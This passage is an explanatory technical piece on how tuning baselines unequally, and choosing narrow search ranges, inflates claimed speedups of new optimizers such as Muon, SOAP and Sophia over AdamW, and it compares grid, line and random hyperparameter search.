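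Apte trained mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of the network's parameters, and compared Muon with constant weight decay to Muon with scaled weight decay. Both versions had the same learning rate and a weight decay of 0.1. Scaled decay gave a lower loss at all four model sizes and reached constant decay's best loss in 22% to 29% fewer steps.

However, at the same λ, scaled decay applies less total decay than the constant rule. It applies 73% as much under Xin's schedule, which lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. If a weight decay of 0.1 is too strong, scaled decay could perform better only because it is weaker, and constant decay with a smaller λ might do as well.

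Xin tested this with 81 training runs on one graphics processor. The models were also mixtures of experts, in three sizes from 1.9 million to 15 million active parameters. They trained on a mixture of web text, Python code and mathematical writing, with 120 tokens per active parameter. For the shared setting, Xin used a rule that Microsoft AI had fitted for its MAI-Base-2 model. The rule predicts a good learning rate and decay product (learning rate times weight decay) from model size. Xin then tuned each method by multiplying the decay product by various factors and fitting a curve to the results. At the smallest size, Xin varied the learning rate as well.

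The table gives the results of tuning only the decay product. The loss is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode one byte of unseen text. The best multiplier is the factor by which the shared decay product must change to suit each method.

| Active parameters | Untuned gap | Tuned gap | Share that survives tuning | Best multiplier, constant decay | Best multiplier, scaled decay |
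|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 15.0 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% | 0.33 | 0.63 |

When Xin tuned both the learning rate and the decay product at the smallest size, the gap shrank to 0.0026, or 7.4% of the untuned gap. Scaled decay saved as much compute as a 1.52-fold speedup at the shared setting, but only as much as a 1.03-fold speedup after tuning.

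Much of the gain disappeared because the shared decay product was further from the best setting for constant decay than for scaled decay. At the smallest size, it was about five times too large for constant decay and almost four times too large for scaled decay. The best decay product for scaled decay was 1.41 times that for constant decay. This is close to the 1.36 that would make the total decay over the run equal, but the uncertainty range (0.88 to 2.25) also includes no difference.

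The tuned results suggest that scaled decay helps more as models grow, while the untuned results alone would suggest that it helps less. Xin attributes the shrinking untuned gap to the shared setting getting closer to constant decay's best setting at larger sizes. That can't be the whole explanation, because the shared setting also got closer to scaled decay's best setting. If the loss curves around the best settings were all equally steep, these two changes would roughly cancel out. The loss may also be less sensitive to the decay product in larger models.

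The evidence that the advantage grows with size is much weaker than the evidence that tuning removes most of the advantage. Xin used only one seed at the two larger sizes. The best multiplier for scaled decay at 3.9 million parameters, and for both methods at 15 million, lay outside the range Xin tried, so further sweeps could change these tuned gaps. Tuning only the decay product may also overstate the share of the advantage that survives, as it did at the smallest size. Xin planned a fourth size, with 51 million active parameters, but did not run it.

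One result remains unexplained. When Xin used a schedule that keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end, the best decay product for scaled decay was 0.29 times that for constant decay. Xin's predictions for this ratio were all 1 or higher.

Xin's shared setting differed from Apte's, where models had 30 million to 310 million active parameters and trained on at least 600 tokens per active parameter. Xin's results show that a gain of roughly the size Apte reported can be mostly a tuning gap, but they don't show what share of Apte's own gain would survive tuning. If that share does rise with model size, it could be well above 10%.

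### Where claims of a twofold speedup came from

Several papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains language models twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues (revised October 2026) checked such claims by tuning every optimizer, including AdamW, separately for each model size and training length. They varied one hyperparameter at a time on models with 130 million to 520 million parameters, then extrapolated the best settings to 1.2 billion parameters.

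To measure a speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at different amounts of training data D:

L(D) = α · D^(−B) + β

From this curve they calculated how many tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss, and divided that number by the number of tokens the other optimizer had used. A speedup of 1.4 means that AdamW needs 40% more tokens.

Much of the earlier work used an AdamW recipe from GPT-3, a 2020 language model, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Wen and colleagues found that changing only this learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with about 100 million parameters. For their 130-million-parameter model, the best value was 0.008, about 13 times the recipe's. An optimizer that is twice as fast as the GPT-3 recipe may therefore be no faster than AdamW with a better learning rate.

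They also looked for what might have inflated the individual claims:

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Feature of the original comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2× | AdamW learning rate below 0.0006; data not fully shuffled |
| Mars | 2× | AdamW baseline similar to Sophia's |
| Muon, in a report from the Kimi developers | 2× | AdamW learning rate of 0.0008 to 0.0009 |
| SPlus | 2× | learning rate constant throughout training |
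| SOAP | 1.4× | separate hyperparameter search for AdamW |

The speedup claimed for SOAP held up best, and it was one of the few for which the researchers had tuned the baseline independently. Wen and colleagues measured a speedup of 1.2 to 1.3 times on models with 300 million and 520 million parameters. They had changed SOAP slightly to save memory, which may explain some of the difference from the original claim.

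Sophia's developers also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data. This made high learning rates unstable, so the best learning rate they found was much lower than it would have been with full shuffling. The AdamW baseline was therefore weak even though it was well tuned for that software. When Wen and colleagues ran Sophia with full shuffling, it was not significantly faster than AdamW on models below about half a billion parameters.

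#### Hyperparameters other than the learning rate

The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, 0.5 for Kron (another recent optimizer) and 0.1 for AdamW, so using 0.1 for all three would favour AdamW. On the 130-million-parameter model, Lion's loss was 3.562 with a weight decay of 0.1 and 3.549 with 0.6, so the shared value would have widened AdamW's lead from 0.020 to 0.033. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers for language models, warns that reusing AdamW's settings can put a new method at a disadvantage.

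The survey also lists what a strong AdamW baseline should tune, including the warmup length, the learning-rate schedule and the limit on gradient size. The warmup length can determine whether training succeeds. In the runs by Wen and colleagues on the 130-million-parameter model, AdamW trained normally with a warmup of 2,000 steps and failed with 500.

#### What remains after tuning

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. Optimizers that treat each weight matrix as a whole, such as Muon, SOAP and Kron, were about 1.3 times as fast on models up to 520 million parameters. Those that update each weight separately were on average less than 1.2 times as fast. So tuning greatly reduced the claimed gains but did not eliminate them.

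At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup fell to about 1.1, and Muon no longer had a higher average score on ten tests of language ability (67.0, against 67.2 for AdamW). With eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, AdamW's loss was 2.752 and Muon's was 2.748. These small differences are uncertain because Wen and colleagues had extrapolated the settings. When they checked AdamW's extrapolated settings against a full search, the extrapolated settings gave a loss up to 0.003 higher, almost as much as the difference between the two optimizers.

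Their fitted curves also predict that AdamW would beat Muon at 7 billion parameters, but this extrapolates to models almost six times larger than any they trained. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), the sequel to their study, Muon is again about 10% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. A variant called MuonH, which controls the size of the weight matrices directly instead of using weight decay, is 20% to 30% faster, and its lead grows with longer training. At 8 billion parameters, MuonH's loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but the researchers chose both optimizers' hyperparameters by hand, so a tuning gap could again explain part of that difference. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) also cites a large study by Khona and colleagues in which Muon and SOAP both beat AdamW with very large batches. The matrix-based optimizers do seem to be better, but how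 much better depends heavily on how they are compared.

### Small choices that reverse a ranking

Once the baseline is well tuned, the remaining differences are often so small that a minor error in one hyperparameter can change the order. Wen and colleagues give an example for the 520-million-parameter model with eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data:

| Optimizer | Loss at best learning rate | Loss at twice that learning rate |
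|---|---|---|
| SOAP | 2.899 | 2.906 |
| Kron | 2.900 | 2.909 |
| Mars | 2.906 | 2.917 |

SOAP ties with Mars if only SOAP's learning rate is doubled, and Kron falls behind Mars if only Kron's is doubled. A factor of two is a small error, since many researchers search learning rates in steps at least that large.

The ranking can also change if the researcher compares the optimizers before training has finished. Their loss curves can cross several times while the learning rate is falling, and an optimizer that improves quickly at first may level off early. Changing the weight decay alone can have this effect. MuonH, by contrast, starts slightly behind the version of Muon with weight decay and overtakes it as the learning rate falls. In the Kimi comparison, some of the models had not reached the end of their learning-rate schedule, which Wen and colleagues think may have favoured Muon significantly.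 They recommend comparing only the final models.

Even careful benchmarks can disagree. Semenov and colleagues (2025) found that Mars and AdEMAMix beat Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, which give noisy gradients and so favour optimizers that average the noise away. Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000 tokens. In their larger experiments, Semenov and colleagues also reused some learning rates from smaller models without further tuning. These were between 0.001 and 0.002, while Wen and colleagues found that 0.004 to 0.008 generally worked better. Because this explanation comes from one of the two groups, an independent test would be useful.

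### Earlier cases

The problem is older than these optimizers and also affects comparisons of models. In 2018, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom used a large automatic search to retune several network designs for language modelling. They found that the LSTM, a standard design from the 1990s, outperformed newer designs when properly regularized (prevented from fitting its training data too closely). In the same year, Lucic and colleagues compared generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by training two networks against each other. They found that most variants reached similar scores with enough tuning and random restarts.

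Choi and colleagues showed in 2019 that optimizer rankings change when researchers also tune the hyperparameters they usually leave fixed. Kaddour and colleagues found in 2023 that tuned AdamW was still competitive for training two older types of language model. Researchers doing this kind of work, including Schmidt and colleagues in their benchmark, usually concluded that nothing reliably beat the established method. The more recent studies found some methods that do beat a tuned baseline, though by much less than their inventors claimed.

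### When an untuned comparison is the right one

One defence of untuned comparisons is that they reflect ordinary use. If most people run a standard recipe and never tune it, the gap measured without tuning is what they would gain by switching. Apte similarly chose a weight decay of 0.1 because three large open models, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used Muon with that value. *Survey of Optimizers* takes a similar view, that using baseline settings from another experiment doesn't invalidate a claimed speedup but does limit what the claim covers.

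This defence is sound if the shared configuration is the one people use, but copying one hyperparameter from a popular recipe is not enough to ensure that. The three large models had peak learning rates of 0.0002 to 0.00025, while Apte's ranged from 0.0048 to 0.010. Apte's set-up lowers the rate for most matrices in wider models, but at the peak, weight decay still removed more than four times as large a fraction of the weights per step as it did in the large models. That could be appropriate for smaller models and shorter runs, but the large models were not trained that way, so using the same weight decay of 0.1 does not reproduce ordinary use.

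The defence also assumes that users can't easily improve the method they already have. But lowering the weight decay means changing one number in a configuration file, and at Xin's smallest size, tuning constant decay recovered most of the gain that scaled decay seemed to offer. Similarly, anyone still using the GPT-3 learning rate on a small model can get a large speedup without changing optimizers. Large developers may already tune these settings. Microsoft AI, for example, searched learning rate and decay product jointly for MAI-Base-2, so for a team like that, the gap to a tuned baseline is the one that reflects ordinary use.

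Testing with a fixed configuration is also reasonable for people who need one set of hyperparameters for many tasks, but the two methods don't need to have the same learning rate or weight decay. When Kasimbeg and colleagues looked for one configuration to use on all nine tasks, they searched 100 candidates for each optimizer separately.

Apte's experiments support the claim that scaled decay needs 22% to 29% fewer steps than constant decay when both use a weight decay of 0.1 and those learning rates. The claim that scaled decay trains models faster compares it with tuned constant decay, so supporting it would require a search for the best constant decay at the same model sizes.

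## Search ranges and settings carried over from other experiments

Tuning both methods with the same number of runs does not guarantee a fair comparison, because a search can only find configurations inside its search space. Two searches of equal size can favor different methods if they vary different hyperparameters or cover different ranges, as in a well-known dispute about Adam and SGD.

### How Adam lost to SGD and then drew level

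Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, compared plain SGD and SGD with momentum (which steps along a running average of recent gradients) to Adam and two other optimizers that rescale the gradient for each weight. The four tasks were classifying small photographs from CIFAR-10, predicting the next character in *War and Peace*, and two versions of parsing English sentences. They ran each experiment from five random starting points.

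They tuned every optimizer in the same way, searching the initial learning rate and the scheme for lowering it, and left everything else at its default. SGD, with or without momentum, did better on held-out data on every task, even where the rescaling methods had an equal or lower training loss. Tuning improved on Adam's default settings in all cases, but it still did worse than SGD on held-out data.

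Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, repeated the photograph experiment with Wilson and colleagues' released code. When they searched only the initial learning rate, they got the same ranking. After they used random search to tune the momentum constant and ε (the small number in Adam's denominator) as well, all four optimizers they tested reached nearly the same test error.

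Choi and colleagues also reproduced part of a 2019 benchmark by Schneider and colleagues, which had tuned only the learning rate. With that narrow search, Adam did worse than momentum on an image task, and plain SGD did slightly better than both on *War and Peace*. When Choi and colleagues tuned all the hyperparameters, Adam beat momentum and momentum beat SGD on both tasks. They used the same random-search procedure for both searches, so the main difference was the search space.

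### Why a more general method should never lose

Adam can imitate SGD with momentum, and ε controls how closely. Without weight decay, Adam changes a weight by

η · m / (√v + ε)

where m and v are the same running averages as in AdamW. Suppose √v is 0.001 for one weight and 0.1 for another. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, Adam divides m by 0.001 for the first weight and by 0.1 for the second, so it scales them very differently. With ε = 100, it divides by 100.001 and 100.1, which are almost equal. Every weight then moves by about (η/100) · m, which is SGD with momentum at a learning rate of η/100.

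Choi and colleagues call this an inclusion relationship. One optimizer includes another if, for every configuration of the other, some sequence of its own configurations produces updates that get arbitrarily close to the other's. Momentum includes plain SGD, since setting the momentum constant to zero gives SGD exactly. Adam includes momentum, provided that its learning-rate schedule can also compensate for a correction Adam makes early in training. With R̄ for the seed-averaged loss, as before, it follows that

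lowest R̄(Adam) ≤ lowest R̄(momentum) ≤ lowest R̄(SGD)

where each term is the lowest loss over all configurations of that optimizer. The best of a larger set of options can't be worse than the best of a subset.

The argument doesn't depend on the task, but one of its two conditions is that the search space contains the settings that let Adam imitate momentum. Wilson and colleagues kept ε at its default of 10⁻⁸, and Adam with ε fixed at that value does not include momentum as a special case. Choi and colleagues therefore treat Adam with a default ε and Adam with a tuned ε as two different optimizers. On that reading, the two studies don't contradict each other, because Wilson and colleagues tested a version of Adam that can do worse than momentum.

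The search must also be long enough to find those settings. Suppose 20% of momentum's configurations are good. Adam's search space also includes ε, and if only a tenth of the ε values work, 2% of its configurations are good. The chance that 20 random runs include at least one good configuration is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 99%, for momentum, and 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, for Adam. Adam would need 149 runs for a 95% chance, while momentum would need 14. With 20 runs each, Adam would often lose, even though it is the more general method and its best configuration is at least as good.

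Choi and colleagues tested whether inclusion predicts results at realistic budgets, using 10, 50 or 100 runs per optimizer, depending on the task. In their main comparison of six optimizers on four tasks, no optimizer did worse than one it includes, within the error bars. On a language-modelling task, Adam reached the target in 60% as many steps as momentum, while on one of the image tasks all the optimizers performed about equally well.

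Those budgets don't count all the tuning. Choi and colleagues chose each final search space after an initial search over a wider one, and repeated the initial search when they had chosen badly. They say this effort "cannot easily be quantified". With the final search spaces, fewer than 20 runs often gave similar results, but someone starting without that preparation would need more. This fits the finding of Sivaprasad and colleagues that tuning only Adam's learning rate works better when the budget is small.

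Inclusion also doesn't predict which of two optimizers will do better when neither can imitate the other. Choi and colleagues found no consistent winner among Adam, NAdam (a look-ahead version of Adam) and RMSprop (one of the rescaling optimizers that Wilson and colleagues had tested).

### Why repeated runs don't solve the problem

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, ran the photograph experiment both ways. When their grid covered only the learning rate and they left Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults, SGD and momentum had higher test accuracy than Adam. When the grid also covered Adam's ε, all three had essentially equal accuracy. The confidence intervals did not reveal the conflict, and each result would have looked sound on its own.

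A confidence interval of this kind measures how much the result varies when the chosen configuration is retrained, not how much it would vary if the researcher had searched a different space. Running more seeds narrows the interval around the best configuration found, but it can't show that a better one lies outside the search range. Cooper and colleagues also argue that statistics is a poor tool for uncertainty about the search space, because researchers don't draw their search spaces at random from any known distribution.

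"Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It" proposes a stricter standard for concluding that one training method beats another. The standard uses an imaginary demon that can run any of a set of allowed searches, with any ranges and seeds, and delete any results, but has limited computing time. A researcher should accept "A beats B" only if the demon could not have produced results that support the opposite conclusion. The paper proves that a modified random search can meet this standard for a given time limit. This guarantees that the conclusions are consistent, but they could still be false.

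Few researchers will follow the full procedure. A version that takes less work is to repeat the comparison with two or three reasonable search spaces and report whether the winner changes. If one space fixes a hyperparameter at its default and another tunes it, comparing the two results shows how much the conclusion depends on that default.

### Choosing the range and the spacing

Using the same search space for every optimizer can be unfair, even for hyperparameters that have the same name. For example, Nesterov momentum, a look-ahead form of momentum, tolerates larger momentum constants than ordinary momentum. Choi and colleagues therefore gave each optimizer its own search space.

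#### Logarithmic scales

Bengio recommends searching the learning rate on a logarithmic scale, which matters most when the range is wide. If a search draws learning rates evenly between 0.00001 and 0.1, about 90% of them are above 0.01, so it hardly tests the small values.

The constants that set how far back an optimizer averages old gradients are better searched on a logarithmic scale of 1 − β. A running average with constant β covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) steps, so 0.9 covers about 10 steps, 0.99 about 100 and 0.999 about 1,000. If a search draws β evenly between 0.9 and 0.999, only 9% of the draws are above 0.99. Choi and colleagues used the logarithmic scale, which gives each tenfold change in the number of steps the same share of the runs.

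For Adam, they also searched ε and the ratio η/ε instead of ε and the learning rate η. A larger ε needs a larger learning rate, so most independent draws of the two pair a large ε with a learning rate that is far too small. In principle, such changes only reduce the number of runs needed, because a long enough search on the original scales would find the same configurations.

#### How fine the grid should be

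The curve of loss against learning rate gives an idea of how much a coarse grid can cost. A bowl through the three successful AdamW runs that Wen and colleagues did on the 130-million-parameter model rises by about 0.015 · d² when the learning rate is d doublings away from the best value. In the worst case, the best value lies halfway between two grid points, and the search gives up the following amount:

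| Step between learning rates | Largest distance from a grid point, in doublings | Loss given up |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.66 | 0.041 |
| 3× | 0.79 | 0.009 |
| 2× | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| 1.4× | 0.25 | 0.001 |

AdamW's lead over Lion on this model was 0.020, so a grid spaced by factors of ten could hide it. Spacing by factors of two is fine enough to detect that gap, but not a gap of 0.005. These numbers are rough because they come from three runs on one model. They are also too optimistic at high learning rates, where training can fail.

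#### When the best value is at the edge

If the best value in a search is the largest or smallest one tried, a better value may lie outside the range. Wilson and colleagues started with five learning rates spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and if the best one was at either end, they added values until it was not. For example, if 2 was the best of 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, they would try 4, and if that was better, 8.

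Suppose a researcher searches learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.004 for both AdamW and Lion, doubling the rate at each step. AdamW's results at the lower rates are missing, but they would probably be worse than at 0.004, because its loss was still falling as the rate rose to that value.

| Highest learning rate tried for AdamW | AdamW's best loss | Position in the range | Lion's best loss | Apparent winner |
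|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 3.550 | edge | 3.549 | Lion, by 0.001 |
| 0.008 | 3.529 | edge | 3.549 | AdamW, by 0.020 |
| 0.016 | 3.529 | inside | 3.549 | AdamW, by 0.020 |

Lion's best learning rate, 0.001, is inside the original range, so Lion needs no extra runs, but AdamW's best is at the edge of its range. One more AdamW run past that edge reverses the ranking, and a second shows that the curve has turned upward. Without these two runs, the researcher would have reported a tie or a small win for Lion, and the comparison would have looked fair because the budgets were equal.

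The extra runs make the budgets unequal. That is worth accepting if the aim is to compare the methods at their best configurations, as long as the same rule applies to every method and the report gives the final number of runs for each. If the aim is to compare them after k runs, the researcher should settle the ranges in a pilot search and then give every method k new runs.

Extending the range is not always necessary. Some hyperparameters have natural limits, such as a weight decay of zero. Sometimes the curve is nearly flat at the edge, which another run will show. Choi and colleagues checked their final searches and found the best values away from the boundaries for every optimizer in every experiment.

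Researchers who can't do more runs can at least mark any selected value that was the largest or smallest they tried, as *Sven* (Bright-Thonney, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) does. Sven is an optimizer designed to reduce the error on every example in a batch at once. Besides the learning rate, it has two hyperparameters that determine how much of this calculation it keeps. The first, k, is the maximum number of directions it may use, and the second, rtol, is a cut-off for discarding weak directions. The paper's tables list every grid and put an arrow next to selected values at the edge of a grid.

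On one version of the CIFAR-10 task, the best cut-off in the original grid was the largest one, 0.01. Bright-Thonney and colleagues added 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, and the best value was again the largest, 0.3. They stopped there and marked it with an arrow to show that it was at the edge of the grid. Sven did poorly on CIFAR-10, and a wider range might have improved the result. An arrow next to k is less worrying, because k can't usefully exceed the batch size, and the selected k often equaled the batch size.

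The marking is incomplete, however, so readers should also check the ranges. On a toy regression task, the configuration selected for L-BFGS, an older method that estimates the curvature of the loss, had the largest value in the grid for two hyperparameters, but neither is marked with an arrow.

A method is probably under-tuned if its best hyperparameter value lies at the edge of the search range. As with unequal budgets, this is a bigger problem when it happens to the baseline than to the new method.

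The grids in the Sven experiments also differed in spacing and size. For most tasks, the standard optimizers' learning rates increased by factors of ten between 0.0001 and 0.1, where most of the selected values lay, while Sven's mostly increased by factors of two or five. On the toy regression task, Sven had 180 configurations and Adam had 8. Some of Sven's configurations were effectively duplicates, because k and the cut-off can have the same effect. On a small language model, Sven had 4 configurations and the baselines had 6 each, so extra tuning doesn't explain its tie with AdamW there.

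### Reusing settings for longer runs and larger models

Full searches take too much compute as models grow, so researchers tune on small models or short runs and reuse the results. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) did this on a large scale in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained 2,900 models in about 30,000 GPU hours to compare 11 optimizers. The models had 124 million to 720 million parameters and included a mixture of experts with 520 million.

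One optimizer benchmark tuned the hyperparameters for each optimizer, model size and batch size on runs close to the Chinchilla-optimal length, from 2.1 billion tokens for the smallest model to 16 billion for the largest. It kept these settings for longer runs and used results from small models to guide the searches on larger ones. AdEMAMix and Mars performed best, with a clear lead on the 720-million-parameter model.

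#### How well the settings transferred

Semenov and colleagues checked several of these reused settings. They trained the 124-million-parameter model on 16.8 billion tokens, eight times as many as in the tuning runs, at five learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.002. For most optimizers, the learning rate chosen in the tuning runs was still the best.

There were exceptions. Lion, Sophia and Signum (which, like Lion, uses only the sign of an averaged gradient) diverged at 0.002. Schedule-Free AdamW, SOAP and D-Muon (a version of Muon that applies weight decay to all the weights) did best at 0.002, the highest rate in the sweep, so they might have done better still at a higher one.

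Other hyperparameters transferred less well:

- **Memory constants.** For AdamW on the longer runs, a constant of 0.999 for the average of squared gradients worked better than the common 0.95. AdEMAMix's slow average also needed a longer memory, with a constant of 0.9999 instead of 0.999.
- **Weight decay.** AdamW, Lion and Signum with a weight decay of 0.5 beat AdamW with 0.1 at every training length except the longest. A researcher who tuned weight decay only on short runs would choose a value too high for long ones.
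- **Warmup.** With a warmup of 8,000 or 32,000 steps, Lion beat AdamW on the longer runs. The usual warmup is about 2,000 steps.

After retuning at 16.8 billion tokens, they doubled the length again without further tuning, and the ranking stayed the same. So a twofold extension seems fairly safe in their set-up, but an eightfold one needed some retuning.

Reusing settings may have changed the winner in the mixture-of-experts experiment. Semenov and colleagues reused all the optimizers' settings from the corresponding ordinary model, to imitate a team with no time for a new search. SOAP beat AdEMAMix on the longest run. The researchers suspect that a longer memory for AdEMAMix would reverse this, because it had restored AdEMAMix's lead over SOAP in a long run of the ordinary model, but they did not test it on the mixture of experts.

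Larger models caused problems mainly for sign-based optimizers. When Semenov and colleagues went from 124 million to 210 million parameters, they kept almost all the settings but had to halve the peak learning rate for Lion and Signum. At 720 million parameters, Lion, Signum and Sophia needed careful retuning to train at all.

Defaults that come with popular software are another kind of reused setting. To test an earlier result in which SOAP beat AdamW, Semenov and colleagues trained a 583-million-parameter model with a similar batch size and training length. They lowered the learning rate to 1% of its peak instead of 10%, used a weight decay of 0.1 instead of a much smaller one, and removed an extra penalty term from the loss. These changes to the defaults put AdamW ahead of SOAP.

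#### Which hyperparameters to tune again

Wen and colleagues used their separate searches to identify which hyperparameters of ten optimizers need retuning at each scale. For each combination of model size and training length, they counted a configuration as near-best if its loss was within 0.0064 of the lowest. They treated a hyperparameter value as safe to reuse if it appeared in a near-best configuration for every combination. If a hyperparameter had no such value, they called it scaling-sensitive.

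| Optimizer | Scaling-sensitive hyperparameters |
|---|---|
| AdamW | learning rate, warmup, weight decay, batch size |
| SOAP | learning rate, warmup, block size |
| Mars | learning rate, warmup, one memory constant |
| Lion | learning rate, one memory constant |
| Muon | learning rate |
| Kron | learning rate |

(SOAP's block size is the size of the pieces into which it divides large matrices to save memory.)

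Wen and colleagues found that the learning rate was scaling-sensitive for all ten optimizers, whereas Semenov and colleagues found that it mostly transfers to longer runs. These findings may be compatible, because Wen and colleagues changed both the model size and the run length, while Semenov and colleagues changed only the length. Neighbouring learning rates in the test by Semenov and colleagues also differed by factors of 1.7 to 3, so they could have missed a small shift.

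The table also shows that AdamW has four hyperparameters that need tuning again and Muon has one, so copying all settings from a small model to a large one would probably hurt AdamW more. However, reusing a hyperparameter that counts as safe could still change a close ranking, because the threshold of 0.0064 is about as large as some differences between optimizers, such as the 0.007 between SOAP and Mars on the long runs of the 520-million-parameter model.

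Instead of copying a value, a researcher can predict it. Wen and colleagues fitted the best value h of each scaling-sensitive hyperparameter to the model size N and the number of training tokens D:

h(N, D) = α · N^(−A) · D^(−B) + β

The four constants α, A, B and β were fitted to the best values from 12 combinations of size and length. The fitted formula lets a setting change smoothly with scale, but its predictions are still based on small models, and four constants are a lot to estimate from 12 points.

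### Why two large benchmarks disagree

Wen and colleagues ranked Muon above Mars, while Semenov and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues attribute this to differences in batch size, learning rates and the tuning of Muon, but call their explanation an "initial investigation". They did not test AdEMAMix, so their results don't directly contradict its first place.

Wen and colleagues' main explanation is that the smaller batches favoured Mars and AdEMAMix. They suspect that the two groups chose different batch sizes because of their hardware, since the 128 processors Wen and colleagues used work efficiently only with large batches.

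The batch-size experiments by Semenov and colleagues don't fit this explanation well. On the 124-million-parameter model, Mars did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens, improved at 131,000 and came second at 262,000. On the largest model, with 720 million parameters, Mars and AdEMAMix were still far ahead with batches of 1 million tokens, more than the minimum of 400,000 that Wen and colleagues used, so batch size alone can't account for the results on that model. Larger batches may help Muon even more than they help Mars, but neither group tested this by retuning both optimizers at several batch sizes.

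There is more support for the idea that Semenov and colleagues set the learning rates too low, because SOAP and D-Muon did best at the highest rate in that sweep. The rates on the large models were 0.001 to 0.002, while Wen and colleagues used 0.004 to 0.008. Mars performed about equally well at all five rates, so a range that stopped too low would have hurt SOAP and D-Muon more than Mars. We don't know how much SOAP and D-Muon would have gained from higher rates.

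**Muon's two learning rates.** Wen and colleagues tuned separate learning rates for Muon's matrices and for the embedding layers, and report that this improved Muon's results. Semenov and colleagues list a separate learning rate among the tuned hyperparameters of basic Muon, but not of D-Muon. Basic Muon had no weight decay on its matrices, which hurt it badly, so neither version combined a separate learning rate with weight decay on the matrices. We don't know whether that combination would have beaten Mars in Semenov and colleagues' set-up.

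There may be other causes that Wen and colleagues don't discuss. Their models read 4,096 tokens at a time, while those of Semenov and colleagues read 512, and the training data also differed. *OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey and benchmark using models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters, found that optimizer rankings change with model size, type of task and the number of tokens the model reads at once. Each ranking could therefore be correct for its own conditions.

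A direct test would retune Mars, AdEMAMix and Muon on the 720-million-parameter model of Semenov and colleagues, with their 1-million-token batches and learning rates up to at least 0.016. Muon would need weight decay and two separate learning rates. If Muon won, the search ranges would explain most of the disagreement. If Mars and AdEMAMix still won, the cause would more likely be the data, the context length, or another difference between the set-ups.

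## Replacing a grid with a line search

A grid search to retune Muon on that 720-million-parameter model would take 125 runs, with five values each for its two learning rates and its weight decay. A line search over the same values takes 13. Whether it finds as good a configuration depends mainly on how much the hyperparameters interact, meaning how much the best value of one changes with the value of another.

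### Steps and costs

With m values for each of d hyperparameters, a grid search takes m^d runs. A line search starts from one configuration, such as published settings or the best configuration from a smaller model, and tunes one hyperparameter at a time, keeping the best values found so far. One pass over all the hyperparameters takes about d · m runs, or exactly d · (m − 1) + 1, because for every hyperparameter after the first, the search has already trained one of the m configurations. The table uses m = 5 and assumes 25 machines that each train one model at a time. A round is the time one run takes.

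| Hyperparameters | Grid: runs | Line search: runs per pass | Grid: rounds | Line search: rounds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 125 | 13 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 625 | 17 | 25 | 4 |
| 8 | 390,625 | 33 | 15,625 | 8 |

The runs in a grid don't depend on each other, so a team with enough machines can do them all at once. A line search can test all the values of one hyperparameter at once, but it has to finish them before starting on the next hyperparameter. With two hyperparameters and 25 machines, the grid takes half as long as the line search, although it uses almost three times as much compute. But a single run of a large language model may occupy all the hardware a team has. The runs then have to be done one at a time, and the line search finishes first because it has fewer of them.

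One can also run all the lines at the same time from the same starting configuration and then combine the best values. This takes two rounds, one for the lines and one to check the combination. However, each line is run without the best values from the others, which can make the combined result much worse.

*Revisiting Multi-Object Tracking Baselines* (2026), a paper on tuning software that follows objects through video, describes a way to reduce the number of runs in each line search. The search tries five evenly spaced values, then narrows the range around the best one and tries five values again, for a total of three rounds. If the new range always runs between the two neighbours of the best value, each later round needs only two new runs. Nine runs then give the same final spacing as 17 evenly spaced runs over the original range. The method also compares the candidate values on a sample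 of the data and tests only the best one on the full set.

### Random search

In a random search, the researcher chooses the number of runs, and all of them can go in parallel. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) compared it with grid searches that another group had used to tune small neural networks on image-classification tasks. The grids covered seven hyperparameters and averaged 100 runs per task. Eight random runs over about the same ranges did as well or better.

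Only one to four of the seven hyperparameters mattered much on any one task. The learning rate always did, but which others mattered varied from task to task. If only one of two hyperparameters matters, a three-by-three grid tries three values of it in nine runs, while nine random runs try nine. A line search with nine runs tries five values of each hyperparameter.

Bergstra and Bengio simulated searches for a target region filling 1% of the search space. Random search needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of hitting it, however many hyperparameters there are. Most grids did worse than random search, and no grid was competitive when the target was long in some directions and short in others. However, Bergstra and Bengio consider grids reliable for one or two hyperparameters.

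When they added two choices about preparing the images, random search needed 32 runs instead of 8 to beat the original grids consistently. With 64 runs, it found better networks than the smaller search had. They estimate that a grid with four settings for the main new choice would have averaged 500 runs.

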